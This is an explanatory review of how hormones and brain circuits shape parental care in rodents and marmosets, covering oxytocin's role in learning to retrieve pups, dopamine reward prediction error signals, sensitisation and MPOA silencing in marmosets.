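Many virgin female laboratory mice care for pups, which supports the idea that hormones adjust an existing circuit rather than create one. The receptor deletions by Ammari and colleagues also support this idea, because they removed the improvement during pregnancy but left virgins' behaviour unchanged.

Repeated exposure to pups can also induce care in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so this care cannot depend on ovarian steroids or pituitary prolactin. Yet Lucas and colleagues found that virgin mice without working prolactin receptors cared for pups poorly. Prolactin may matter more in a brief test than after days of contact with pups, or the lack of prolactin signaling during development may have altered the mice's brains.

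Hormones still make a practical difference. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* notes that virgin females, even when they care for pups, are less motivated by them than lactating mothers are. Results from laboratory mice may also understate the importance of hormones, because most wild virgin female mice kill pups. Rats, rabbits and sheep depend much more on the hormonal changes of pregnancy to begin caring for their young promptly.

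Ammari and colleagues do not know whether long contact with pups changes galanin neurons in the same way as pregnancy. A virgin that has learned to care for pups may have circuits altered like those of a new mother, or different changes in the brain may produce much the same behaviour.

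## What does oxytocin do for caregiving?

A female mouse can start caring for pups because she has been pregnant or has lived with another mouse's litter. Jamieson and Kohl report that the brain releases more oxytocin around birth, and that oxytocin neurons also become more active when virgin females have repeated contact with pups. Oxytocin is therefore a good candidate for a signal that starts care, although mice born without it can still become competent mothers.

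### Oxytocin in the blood and in the brain

The hypothalamus contains large and small oxytocin neurons. The large ones send fibres to the pituitary gland, which releases oxytocin into the blood. During labour, pressure on the cervix triggers this release, and the oxytocin makes the womb contract. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) note in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that rising oestrogen makes a woman's womb about a hundred times more sensitive to oxytocin in the hours before labour.

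Milk release depends on positive feedback. In rats, suckling makes the large neurons release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. This oxytocin excites the same neurons and prepares more of their stored oxytocin for release, until the neurons fire together in bursts. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the mammary glands eject milk.

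In the brain, oxytocin comes from these dendrites, from side branches of the large neurons' fibres, and from the small neurons in the PVN. The small neurons can also activate the large ones, so the brain and the blood may receive oxytocin at the same time. Researchers can separate oxytocin's effects in the brain from its effects in the rest of the body by choosing where to deliver it. The review *Social bonding* reports that in ewes that had never had a lamb, oxytocin increased maternal behaviour when delivered to the brain but not to the rest of the body.

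### Infusing and blocking oxytocin

Pedersen and Prange (1979) gave oestrogen to virgin rats without ovaries, then infused oxytocin into the fluid-filled spaces of their brains. The rats began to behave maternally towards pups.

Leng and colleagues advise caution about this result. One other laboratory reproduced it, but others could not, apparently because small details mattered, such as how long the rats had to get used to the test cage. The effective dose, 400 nanograms, is more oxytocin than a rat's whole brain contains. By comparison, one nanogram was enough to increase sexual receptivity in female rats treated with steroid hormones.

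A very large dose of oxytocin can show that the brain is able to respond to it, but not that it normally does. Blocking experiments are better evidence because they interfere with the animal's own oxytocin. *Impairments in the Initiation of Maternal Behavior in Oxytocin Receptor Knockout Mice* summarises several of these experiments in rats. Infusing an oxytocin blocker into the brain after birth delayed the start of maternal care, as did damaging the PVN. Giving the blocker several days after care had begun had no effect.

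A change in oxytocin receptors may explain why the 1979 experiment required oestrogen. Jamieson and Kohl report that the number of these receptors rises temporarily around birth in several brain regions, including the MPOA and BNST. Without this rise, the same amount of oxytocin would probably have less effect.

### How oxytocin changes the auditory cortex

In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015) investigated where oxytocin acts when a virgin female mouse learns to retrieve pups. They excluded the roughly 30% of virgins that retrieved or mauled pups at the first meeting, then housed the others with a mother and her litter and tested them repeatedly. Within 12 hours, 20 of 36 virgins injected with oxytocin had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of 27 injected with salt solution. Activating the virgins' own oxytocin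 neurons with light had a similar effect, and 5 of 7 retrieved pups.

Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during the tests, but it took longer. After two days, the groups did not clearly differ. After six days, 9 of 19 virgins given oxytocin had retrieved pups, compared with 2 of 16 controls.

These injections went into the body, so they could not show which part of the brain mattered. The researchers then infused oxytocin directly into the left auditory cortex of other virgins. Twelve of 16 retrieved within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 controls. *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* later supported this result with a form of oxytocin that stays inactive until light reaches it. Virgins given it in the left auditory cortex were more likely to retrieve within 12 hours if the light was on.

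Marlin and colleagues investigated what oxytocin changed in the cortex by recording from individual neurons in anaesthetised mice while playing pup calls. Each neuron receives excitation, which pushes it towards firing, and inhibition, which holds it back. Naive virgins received about as much of each as mothers did, but their excitation and inhibition were poorly matched. Across different calls, the correlation between the strengths of the two was 0.67 in mothers, 0.62 in virgins that had learned to retrieve pups, and −0.13 in naive virgins.

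The timing of inhibition and excitation also matched better in experienced females. When inhibition closely follows excitation, it limits firing to brief moments, so the neuron responds similarly each time the female hears the same call. When the two are unrelated, inhibition may cancel excitation at one moment and fail to restrain it at another.

The researchers then tried to produce the mothers' pattern in naive virgins by playing a pup call for three to five minutes while applying oxytocin to the cortex or releasing it there with light. The neurons changed in stages:

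1. Inhibition weakened within a minute.
2. Excitation grew over several minutes. After pairing with applied oxytocin, it was 44% stronger on average, while inhibition was 34% weaker. The neurons fired more in response to the call, but not at consistent times.
3. Over the next hour or so, inhibition recovered and began to follow the pattern of the excitation. The neurons' firing then became more consistent from one playing of the call to the next.

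The initial weakening makes sense because many inhibitory neurons have oxytocin receptors, including about 30–40% of the cells in two major classes. Oxytocin seems to create a short period in which pup calls can change the cortex, and the change outlasts the hormone.

This would explain why blocking oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex had no significant effect on females that already retrieved pups. But the groups were small, and retrieval did fall, from 96% to 80% in eight females given one blocker and from 100% to 87% in three given another. Oxytocin there may still have a small role after learning.

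### Learning to hear a call or paying more attention?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, interprets these results differently in *on oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*. He notes that the oxytocin-sensitive cells are interneurons, which connect only to nearby cells, so they cannot directly send a signal to the hypothalamus that a sound came from a pup. He therefore doubts that they do much to solve the symbol-grounding problem.

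Byrnes suggests that oxytocin makes a mother more attentive to all sounds, because a mother with a nest of pups has more reason to investigate every noise than a solitary mouse, which can run from danger. He also questions the statistics of the infusion experiment, because the researchers reported only whether each mouse retrieved pups within 12 hours and may have chosen that cutoff after seeing the data. He still thinks the effect is probably real.

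The recordings provide some evidence against a general increase in attention. Neurons responded to pure tones about equally in mothers, experienced virgins and naive virgins, so the lasting change seems fairly specific to pup calls. However, the animals were anaesthetised, which might have hidden a difference in attention.

Byrnes's argument about motivation is harder to answer, because a clearer response to a pup's call would help a female notice and find the pup but would not explain why she wants to fetch it. That motivation probably depends on other parts of the brain, including the MPOA and the dopamine system.

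### How pup calls release oxytocin

Pup calls can also cause a mother's brain to release oxytocin. Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries*, recorded from oxytocin neurons in the PVN of awake mouse mothers. They played 15 to 18 distress calls over 30 to 40 seconds. The neurons' average firing rate later rose from 2.9 to 5.0 spikes per second, although they did not respond to each call as it played. Pure tones, adult calls and artificial sounds with some of the features of pup calls did not cause this increase.

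The calls reach the oxytocin neurons through the posterior intralaminar thalamus, which receives signals from the auditory cortex and from a hearing centre in the midbrain. In brain slices, 50 of 67 oxytocin neurons received input from this region, but the input was too weak to make them fire. Repeating the input for three minutes weakened the inhibition that normally restrains these neurons.

The repeated input activates NMDA receptors, which can trigger lasting changes in a neuron's connections. Valtcheva and colleagues propose that the neuron then removes some of its receptors for inhibitory signals. Other signals can then make the neuron fire more easily, and this effect lasted at least 20 minutes.

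A single call is therefore unlikely to release much oxytocin, but persistent calling can. The mothers likewise needed to hear about 42 calls on average before they approached a loudspeaker. When the researchers silenced the path from the thalamus to the PVN, the mothers no longer preferred the loudspeaker playing calls.

Silencing this pathway had less effect on retrieval of real pups, which also provide smell and touch. Over ten trials, 11 mothers retrieved normally at first but less often in trials six to ten, though they were no slower when they did retrieve. The pathway seems to help a mother keep responding to pups, perhaps partly by releasing oxytocin in the VTA, where it can affect dopamine neurons.

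### How virgins learn from mothers

Pup calls did not significantly activate the oxytocin neurons in virgin females, so something else must trigger oxytocin release while a virgin learns to care for pups. To find it, Carcea and colleagues, in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed virgins that lived with a mother and litter for four days, while recording from neurons in the virgins' PVN.

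Virgins that lived with a mother and pups began to retrieve reliably on the second day, sooner than virgins that lived with pups alone. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back, which the researchers call shepherding. Mothers rarely did this when there were no pups. Virgins that were shepherded more on the first day retrieved more pups at the end of that day.

Being shepherded and entering a nest with pups both activated the virgins' oxytocin neurons. Silencing these neurons delayed the start of pup retrieval but had little effect on virgins that had already begun retrieving pups.

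Some of the virgins' PVN neurons, including oxytocin neurons, also responded when a mother retrieved a pup nearby. To test whether watching was enough to teach retrieval, Carcea and colleagues let virgins that lived apart from pups observe ten retrievals a day for four days. They tested each virgin about 30 minutes after each session and counted her as having learned if she retrieved a pup at least once.

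| Condition while the mother retrieved | Virgins that learned |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgin lacks the oxytocin receptor | 3 of 10 |
| Transparent barrier, salt solution in left auditory cortex | 7 of 9 |
| Transparent barrier, oxytocin blocker in left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |

The large difference between the transparent and opaque barriers shows that sight matters. The evidence from virgins without the receptor is weaker, because the difference between 3 of 10 and 12 of 19 could be due to chance. The blocker experiment is better evidence that virgins need oxytocin to learn this way, and it also shows that the left auditory cortex is one place where the hormone acts.

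Visual information seems to reach the oxytocin neurons from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that processes sight. With this pathway stimulated, 4 of 5 virgins behind an opaque barrier learned to retrieve pups, compared with 1 of 6 controls.

However, these virgins may not have been imitating the mother. Jamieson and Kohl describe a recent preprint in which even videos of adult mice in situations unrelated to parenting promoted care, through the same pathway. Seeing another mouse may be arousing enough to release oxytocin. If pups are calling at the time, the auditory cortex could become more responsive to their calls. The virgin would then be learning to recognise a pup in need, while her existing care circuits produced the caring behaviour.

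### Fathers and other males

Oxytocin neurons also change in male mice when they become fathers, even though males do not go through pregnancy. Inada and colleagues (2022) used a modified rabies virus to compare the inputs to these neurons in virgin males and fathers. In fathers, the neurons had much stronger excitatory connections from the lateral hypothalamus, an area better known for its role in feeding and arousal. *The neural connections of oxytocin-mediated parental behavior in male mice* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same subject.

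Activating these connections in virgin males made them less likely to attack pups. This supports the idea that the new wiring contributes to the change from attack to care.

Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that make melanin-concentrating hormone probably affect care in some way besides exciting oxytocin neurons. In *Novel aspect of oxytocin neurons mediating parental behavior and aversive burying behavior*, Xiong, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024) used light to activate PVN oxytocin neurons in virgin male mice, and the males began to care for pups. This no longer worked after they destroyed some of the melanin-concentrating hormone neurons. If those neurons affected care only by exciting oxytocin neurons, activating the oxytocin neurons directly should have made up for the loss.

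Oxytocin may be more important for care in male mice than in females. The review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* describes oxytocin's role in females as relatively moderate, in contrast to its role in males. This may be because pregnancy gives females other signals that can start care.

There is also some evidence from another rodent, the mandarin vole. In *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, researchers injected oxytocin into the bodies of virgin voles. Males that already cared for pups approached and retrieved them sooner, while the behavior of caring females did not change. Among voles that attacked pups, both sexes took longer to begin attacking.

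The injections also reduced the odds of an attack by about 70% in each sex. The study calls both effects statistically significant, but the result for males missed the usual threshold (p = 0.081). The tests of how quickly voles acted were small, with only five caring males and seven that attacked.

### Animals born without oxytocin or its receptor

Oxytocin does not seem to be essential for maternal behaviour in mice. Leng and colleagues report that mice lacking either oxytocin or its receptor show apparently normal maternal behaviour. Their pups still cannot survive without help, because the mothers cannot release milk.

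*Impairments in the Initiation of Maternal Behavior in Oxytocin Receptor Knockout Mice* found a clearer problem at the start of care, when mothers without the receptor abandoned their pups more often than controls. The researchers had removed the controls' nipples, so neither group could feed its young. When mothers without the receptor did begin to care for their pups, they spent as much time in the nest as controls, and built nests, groomed pups and retrieved them just as well.

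This comparison may understate the effect of losing the receptor, because it leaves out the mothers that never began to care for their pups. In another comparison, 67% of the pups of mothers without the receptor were dead or eaten by the first day after birth, even though the researchers had found no deficit in the mothers' care. Lack of milk may have contributed to these deaths, so they do not directly measure neglect.

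Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024), in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset*, provide better evidence that the problem lies in the brain. They report that mouse mothers lacking the oxytocin receptor only in the forebrain also abandon their first litters. These mothers still have receptors in the womb and mammary glands, so problems with labour or milk probably don't explain the abandonment. They also identified the shell (outer part) of the nucleus accumbens as one place where mothers need the receptor to begin caring for their pups.

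Prairie voles form long-lasting pairs, and both parents care for the young. Earlier drug experiments suggested that the voles needed oxytocin for both pairing and parental care. Blocking oxytocin in the brain stopped females from forming a preference for their partner, and blocking its receptor in the nucleus accumbens stopped virgin females from caring for pups.

Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to produce prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a review by members of the same team, reports that these voles still preferred their partner after living together for a week. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* notes that this was true of both sexes. The voles also cared for their own young and raised them to weaning.

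The receptor does seem to affect how a relationship begins. In the 2026 vole study *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, females without the receptor were less friendly than normal when first investigating an unfamiliar male, while males without it were friendlier than normal towards unfamiliar females. These females still became friendlier towards their partners over time.

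### Why losing the receptor has such a limited effect

A drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor stopped virgin voles from caring for pups, but voles born without the receptor became capable parents. Animals born without it may develop other ways to start care, which an adult given a blocker has no time to do. The results could also differ because the drug study tested virgins while the gene-editing study tested parents, or because the drug affected related receptors.

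Any compensation for missing oxytocin is also incomplete. Leng and colleagues describe experiments in which mice without oxytocin could not recognise a young mouse they had met before. One nanogram of oxytocin in the brain restored this ability, so these mice could still respond to the hormone.

Vasopressin is another possible substitute, and it would be available without any change in development. It differs from oxytocin in only two of its nine amino acids, and each hormone can activate some of the other's receptors. Jamieson and Kohl report that infusing vasopressin into rats' brains increases maternal care, while blocking its receptors reduces care. Vasopressin could therefore maintain care in mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor, but the similarity of the two hormones does not show that it does so.

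Another possibility is that oxytocin matters mainly for starting care and learning how to give it, which fits the widest range of evidence from mice and rats. Oxytocin blockers delay care in new rat mothers but have no effect a few days later. Silencing oxytocin neurons in virgin mice hinders them only until they have learned to retrieve pups. Mouse mothers without the oxytocin receptor also have the most difficulty at the beginning.

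But oxytocin still influences experienced mothers. Valtcheva and colleagues found that blocking its receptors in the VTA made mouse mothers less likely to retrieve pups, and Logeman and colleagues found that deleting the receptor near the MPOA made mothers slower to retrieve them. Oxytocin probably helps sustain a mother's response to her pups, even if she can care for them without it.

More than one of these explanations may be correct. Researchers could test for compensation by removing the receptor throughout the brain in adult females shortly before they give birth. If these females had much more trouble caring for their young than females born without the receptor, that would be good evidence that the brain can adapt to an early loss. Blocking vasopressin receptors in both groups would show how much of the remaining care depends on vasopressin.

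## How do dopamine and practice make infants rewarding?

A female that hears a pup well still needs a motive to fetch it. Researchers can measure this motive by making her work for access to pups. Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Mother rats bar-press for pups*, first trained female rats to press a bar for sweet cereal, until they pressed 50 times in 30 minutes. After the rats had given birth, each press sent a pup down a chute into the food hopper instead. Pressing a bar is not part of natural care, so a rat that keeps doing it probably wants the pups.

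Damage to the MPOA reduced pressing for pups in both new mothers and experienced mothers whose oestrous cycles had resumed. In new mothers, damage to the amygdala also reduced pressing. Damage to the nucleus accumbens did not, although these rats were worse at retrieving and caring for pups. A rat can therefore be willing to work for pups but care for them poorly.

Mice will work for pups too. *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment in which lactating mice pressed a lever for a pup much more often than virgin females did. *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward* (Day and Shea, 2025) reviews a 1973 test in which virgin female mice chose between two levers. One gave limited access to pups behind a barrier, and the other gave access to pups they could carry to a nest. The virgins consistently preferred the second lever, so retrieving a pup may be rewarding in itself.

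### Pups compared with cocaine

Another test measures which place an animal prefers after it has learned what to expect in each. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* describes a version for rat mothers. Four days after giving birth, each mother explores the apparatus for an hour. She then learns over four days to associate one compartment with pups and another with cocaine. The cocaine session comes last each day so the drug clears before the next session.

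*Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli* (Mattson et al., 2001) used this kind of test to compare pups with cocaine. Day and Shea report that mothers preferred pups eight days after giving birth. Jamieson and Kohl describe a similar result as a difference in lever pressing, but the study they cite measured preferences for cues. The cocaine experiments show which compartment a mother prefers, not how hard she would work for a pup or a dose. Her choice could also depend on the dose and how long she has been away from her litter.

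### Numan's model of maternal motivation

Numan has proposed a model of how signals from a pup come to attract an adult. Late in pregnancy, hormones and oxytocin make the MPOA responsive to pups. The model then has four steps:

1. Signals from a pup activate MPOA neurons that connect to the VTA.
2. Dopamine neurons in the VTA release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens.
3. Dopamine inhibits accumbens neurons that normally hold back the ventral pallidum, a nearby region that helps to produce movement towards rewards.
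4. The ventral pallidum can now respond to signals about the pup from the amygdala, and the adult approaches.

The MPOA also inhibits pathways that would make the adult avoid the pup. In this model, dopamine lets signals that already reach the ventral pallidum affect behaviour, but it carries no detailed information about the pup.

In the first step, MPOA neurons probably activate dopamine neurons indirectly. Day and Shea explain that MPOA neurons mostly inhibit VTA cells that do not make dopamine. Some of those cells normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, so inhibiting them lets the dopamine neurons become more active. Researchers still disagree about which cells and transmitters make this connection.

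### What happens without dopamine

In *Mesotelencephalic dopamine system and reproductive behavior in the female rat* (1991), Hansen and colleagues tested whether rat mothers need dopamine by injecting the VTA with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Mothers injected during lactation had lasting trouble retrieving pups, but they nursed, built nests and attacked intruders normally. A general movement problem is therefore unlikely to explain their trouble with retrieval.

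Rats injected during pregnancy seemed completely unresponsive to pups, but rats injected eight weeks before birth showed no deficit, perhaps because their brains had time to adapt to the loss.

The table compares this result with others that Day and Shea review. Muscimol is a drug that temporarily silences neurons.

| Treatment in female rats | Effect on retrieval | Effect on nursing |
|---|---|---|
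| Toxin in the VTA during lactation | Impaired | None |
| Dopamine blocker given to healthy mothers | Impaired | None |
| Dopamine blocker in the accumbens | Impaired | Increased |
| Muscimol in the accumbens | Little or none | Little or none |
| Muscimol in the ventral pallidum | Impaired | Reduced |

Numan's model can explain why blocking dopamine in the accumbens impairs retrieval but silencing the accumbens does not. If dopamine works by inhibiting accumbens neurons, silencing those neurons has much the same effect as dopamine, and the ventral pallidum can respond. Blocking dopamine leaves the neurons active, so they continue to inhibit the ventral pallidum.

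The model doesn't fit all the evidence. Destroying only the shell of the accumbens impairs retrieval. Day and Shea also describe dopamine as activating the accumbens neurons that connect to the ventral pallidum, which would inhibit the pallidum rather than release it. Dopamine's effect may differ between groups of accumbens neurons, which makes step 3 the least certain part of the model.

### Why some mothers lick their pups more

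Rat mothers differ in how much they lick and groom their pups. Champagne and colleagues (2004), cited in *Experience-Regulated Neuronal Signaling in Maternal Behavior*, showed that dopamine in the accumbens rises when a mother licks her pups. Jamieson and Kohl report that the size of this dopamine signal is related to individual differences in maternal behaviour. A larger signal could cause a mother to lick more or result from her licking more.

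Oxytocin may account for some of the variation. Jamieson and Kohl cite Shahrokh and colleagues (2010) as evidence that oxytocin acting in the VTA increases dopamine release in the accumbens, and that this effect is related to how much a mother grooms her pups. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* reports that oxytocin activates the dopamine system when rat mothers lick their pups. This fits the later finding that blocking oxytocin receptors in the VTA makes mouse mothers retrieve fewer pups.

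More dopamine does not always improve care. According to *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect*, raising dopamine in rats with cocaine before they give birth impairs their care of the pups. The timing of dopamine release seems to matter as well as the amount.

### Reward prediction error

Timing matters particularly if dopamine is a learning signal. In many learning tasks, dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This difference is called the reward prediction error, and many reinforcement learning algorithms use it too. Let *r* be the reward received, *V* the reward expected and *δ* the error:

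*δ* = *r* − *V*

After each trial, the animal changes its expectation by a fraction *α* of the error:

new *V* = *V* + *αδ*

As an illustration, suppose each pup is worth a reward of 1, *α* is 0.3, and a virgin female expects no reward at first.

| Trial | Expected reward *V* | Error *δ* | New *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.760 |

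The error falls by 30% on each trial, although the pup remains equally rewarding. If dopamine neurons signal *δ*, a shrinking response to pups would mean the female is learning to expect the reward, not that she is losing interest. If she found no pup on the fifth trial, the error would be 0 − 0.76 = −0.76, and dopamine activity should drop below its usual level.

### Dopamine signals during pup retrieval

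*A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* (2022) tested whether dopamine works this way in virgin females that were learning to retrieve pups. Xie, Huang and colleagues recorded from VTA dopamine neurons with fibre photometry over six days, and their preprint, *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice*, describes the design in detail. Activity rose when a female touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. At first, this response was about as large as the one to an unexpected treat.

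The researchers compared three groups with different amounts of practice:

| Housing | Number of mice | Daily tests | Dopamine signal | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mother and her litter | 6 | Three sessions with 5 pups | Fell quickly | Fast |
| Without a mother or pups | 7 | One session with 5 pups | Stayed high | Slower |
| Without a mother or pups | 3 | Three sessions with 8 pups | Fell quickly | Fast |

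The signal fell in the last group even though those mice met pups only during tests. This suggests that practice, rather than living with a family, caused the fall, but the group had only three mice.

Xie and colleagues also found, looking at individual trials, that after a large dopamine response a mouse tended to approach the next pup faster than she had approached the last one. They took this as a sign that she adjusts her behaviour after each dopamine signal. However, large responses also tended to come on trials when she had approached slowly. This correlation is fairly weak evidence, because an unusually slow approach will usually be followed by a faster one whatever dopamine does.

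A second experiment tested expectation more directly. Thirteen virgins waited outside a box with two compartments, only one of which they could enter. One tone meant a pup was probably in the accessible compartment, and a different tone meant it was probably in the inaccessible one. The tones were right more than 90% of the time. One second after the tone ended, a door began to open.

With training, dopamine neurons responded more when the door opened and less when the mouse reached the pup. They also responded more strongly to an unexpected pup than to an expected one, and their activity dipped slightly when an expected pup was missing. A prediction error would explain this pattern more easily than boredom with pups would.

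Most mice, however, showed little or no dopamine response to the tones. This does not fit so well, since the tone was the earliest sign that a pup was available. The mice had apparently learned something about the tones, because activity just before they entered the compartment was higher after the tone for an accessible pup. Perhaps the door was a clearer signal.

### Silencing dopamine during contact

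In their final experiment, Xie and colleagues used optogenetics to silence the dopamine neurons of seven virgin mice whenever a mouse's snout entered a small circle around the pup. They did this on every other trial for four days and compared the mice with eight controls.

The treated mice learned much more slowly than controls. They took longer to approach pups but differed little from controls once they were close. They were just as slow on trials without the light as on trials with it, so silencing seems to have affected what they learned from each encounter rather than their ability to retrieve the pup at that moment.

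Silencing may have removed the signal that normally reinforces retrieval, or it may have acted as a negative prediction error, making contact with a pup seem worse than expected. Either explanation would support the idea that a mouse learns through dopamine how valuable pups are.

The experiment could not test whether dopamine helps a mouse set out towards a pup, because the light came on only when she was already close. Other evidence suggests that it does. Dopamine blockers impair retrieval in rat mothers that already know how to retrieve pups, and stimulating the fibres that MPOA *Esr1* neurons send to the VTA makes mouse mothers retrieve pups within seconds. Dopamine probably affects both current motivation and learning. Shea argues in *Complementary influences of noradrenaline and dopamine in orchestrating a motivated social behavior* that noradrenaline, another transmitter, invigorates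 a retrieval already under way.

### The orbitofrontal cortex

The cortex also affects these dopamine signals. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Influences Dopamine Dynamics Associated with Alloparental Behavioral Acquisition in Female Mice* (2025), Tasaka, Hagihara and colleagues studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that helps animals link what they sense with its value. They killed about 30% of one class of the region's output neurons in virgin females, then housed the mice with a mother and litter. After two days, every control mouse retrieved all six pups within four minutes, but 5 of the 12 treated mice did not. The treated mice began investigating pups as quickly as the controls, so they still noticed the pups.

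Silencing these neurons with light while virgins met pups also slowed learning. Silencing them only during daily contact with pups, and not during the retrieval test, still slowed learning, but less.

Some of the same neurons respond to other rewards. Of the neurons that became more active when thirsty mice drank sugar water, 35% belonged to a group that responded when a mouse touched a pup, which is more than expected by chance.

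Tasaka and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex while recording from VTA dopamine neurons. Silencing reduced the neurons' response during retrieval on the first two days of successful retrieval, especially the first. It had no such effect once the same mice had become mothers. In a separate experiment, silencing reduced dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, only on the first day.

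Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex also made the dopamine signal decline less as the mice gained experience. Tasaka and colleagues suggest that this region may help produce the prediction error. Silencing it made the dopamine response smaller, whereas removing the expectation *V* should have made the error larger, so the region may instead contribute information about the reward or about how new the experience is. The experiments did not target the direct connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the VTA, so the signal may take an indirect route.

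### Sensitisation

In a process called sensitisation, repeated contact with infants can lead adults that ignore, avoid or attack them to start providing care. Jamieson and Kohl cite Rosenblatt's 1967 work on rats as early evidence that sensitisation can happen without ovarian or pituitary hormones.

Sensitisation takes rats several days, whereas many virgin female mice care for pups immediately and improve quickly. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, ten virgins took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day, 168 seconds on the second and 73 seconds on the third. Mothers took 67 seconds on their first test.

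Sensitisation seems to change several parts of the existing caregiving network. Repeated exposure to pups increases activity in the MPOA and oxytocin neurons of female mice, and in the nucleus accumbens of males. It also weakens the aversion-related pathways to the lateral habenula and the locus coeruleus.

A pup could therefore become more attractive because contact with it is rewarding, because the pup becomes less unpleasant, or both. Jamieson and Kohl cite an experiment in which repeated exposure to pups without physical contact reduced infanticide and increased care in virgin male mice. The reward of touching a pup cannot explain that change, so familiarity may matter too. Virgin females can also learn to care for pups by watching mothers.

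Sensitised animals can stay responsive to pups for weeks or months. Experience can also make care more robust. Numan notes that virgin rodents that care for pups in their home cages often fail to retrieve them in an unfamiliar place, but start to after more experience.

### Reward, skill and attachment

At least part of the reward seems to be innate, because Xie and colleagues saw a large dopamine response on the first day of testing, before the virgins had much experience of pups. They conclude that the reward is contact with the pup, which fits the timing of the dopamine peak. But the virgins in the 1973 lever test preferred pups they could retrieve, so getting a pup to the nest may also be rewarding. Day and Shea suggest placing barriers between the steps of retrieval to find out which steps matter.

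The size of the reward can change as well. Lactating mice work harder for pups than virgins do, which suggests that pregnancy or lactation makes pups more rewarding. In the equations, this would increase *r*, while practice changes *V*.

The virgin mice mostly learned to approach pups sooner and to recognise events that predict pups, such as an opening door. First-time mothers can retrieve pups well almost immediately, so practice is not the only way to become good at it. The dopamine results from virgin mice may explain little about how a mother's care begins.

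Attachment to a particular infant is separate from finding infants rewarding. Numan notes that rat mothers will care for other mothers' pups. Newborn rats cannot move between nests, so a mother that cares for whatever pups are in her nest will rarely be caring for another mother's. Ewes live in flocks with lambs that can wander, and they accept only the lamb whose smell they have learned.

Numan suggests that a mother's first experience with her young strengthens the connections from the amygdala to the ventral pallidum, which could explain why she remains attracted to infants after the hormones of pregnancy have gone. He considers this a strong possibility, not an established result. It does not explain how the reward becomes tied to one individual, and the mouse experiments don't show this either, because they tested how females responded to pups in general.

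## How much of this holds for humans and other primates?

The best primate evidence on the caregiving network comes from the common marmoset, a small South American monkey that shares infant care within the family, as many humans do. Mothers usually have twins, and the parents and older siblings carry them almost constantly for the first three weeks. By four weeks, a pair of twins weighs about 30% as much as a parent, and marmosets move, eat and play less while carrying an infant.

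### Silencing the preoptic area in marmosets

In the marmoset version of the retrieval test, researchers put an infant in a warm basket at the end of a short tunnel. They let one family member through, time how long it takes to pick up the infant, and watch the pair for ten minutes. A marmoset that no longer wants to carry an infant bites it, scratches it or rubs it against the cage until the infant lets go. The test therefore measures both how quickly a marmoset responds to an infant and how well it tolerates carrying one.

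Researchers at RIKEN first used this test on older siblings after destroying part of the MPOA. They targeted the area containing neurons with the calcitonin receptor, which the same laboratory had linked to risk-taking care in mice. Six siblings lost an average of 68% of this area. They still picked infants up about as quickly as before, but rejected them sooner and more often, and carried them less. Similar damage to the septum, just above the MPOA, had much weaker effects in six other siblings.

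In *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* (2023), Kurachi, Shinozuka and colleagues then silenced the same area for a few hours with the drug muscimol. They tested 15 siblings, some of which already had permanent damage on one side. The siblings picked up the infant in 32 of 33 sessions after a control infusion, but in only 8 of 27 after muscimol. The effect was gone by the next day.

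High doses of muscimol made the marmosets drowsy, so the researchers used the largest dose that left each animal alert and active. The siblings' contact with other family members did not change significantly, so they were not avoiding company in general. But in the family cage, the drop in carrying was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded one female, who had spent most of a session huddled with relatives while an infant moved across the group. The evidence is therefore strongest for one-to-one encounters, and the paper's claim that silencing "abolishes" infant care is slightly too strong.

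Muscimol delayed retrieval, but permanent damage did not. Kurachi and colleagues suggest that other brain regions may have had time to compensate. The damage may also have missed a nearby part of the MPOA that affects how quickly a marmoset responds.

The same study tested two of the chemical signals that affect care in mice:

| Infusion into the marmoset MPOA | Siblings tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
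| Amylin, which acts on the calcitonin receptor | 6 | Less rejection and more carrying; no change in retrieval speed |
| A calcitonin receptor blocker | 8 | Inconclusive; a possible increase in rejection (p = 0.06) |
| A drug that suppresses oxytocin signalling | 4 | Less body contact with parents and other siblings; no clear effect on infant care |

The amylin result agrees with the work on mice. The oxytocin result suggests that contact with infants and contact with older relatives depend on partly different signals, but four animals are too few to rule out a role for oxytocin in infant care.

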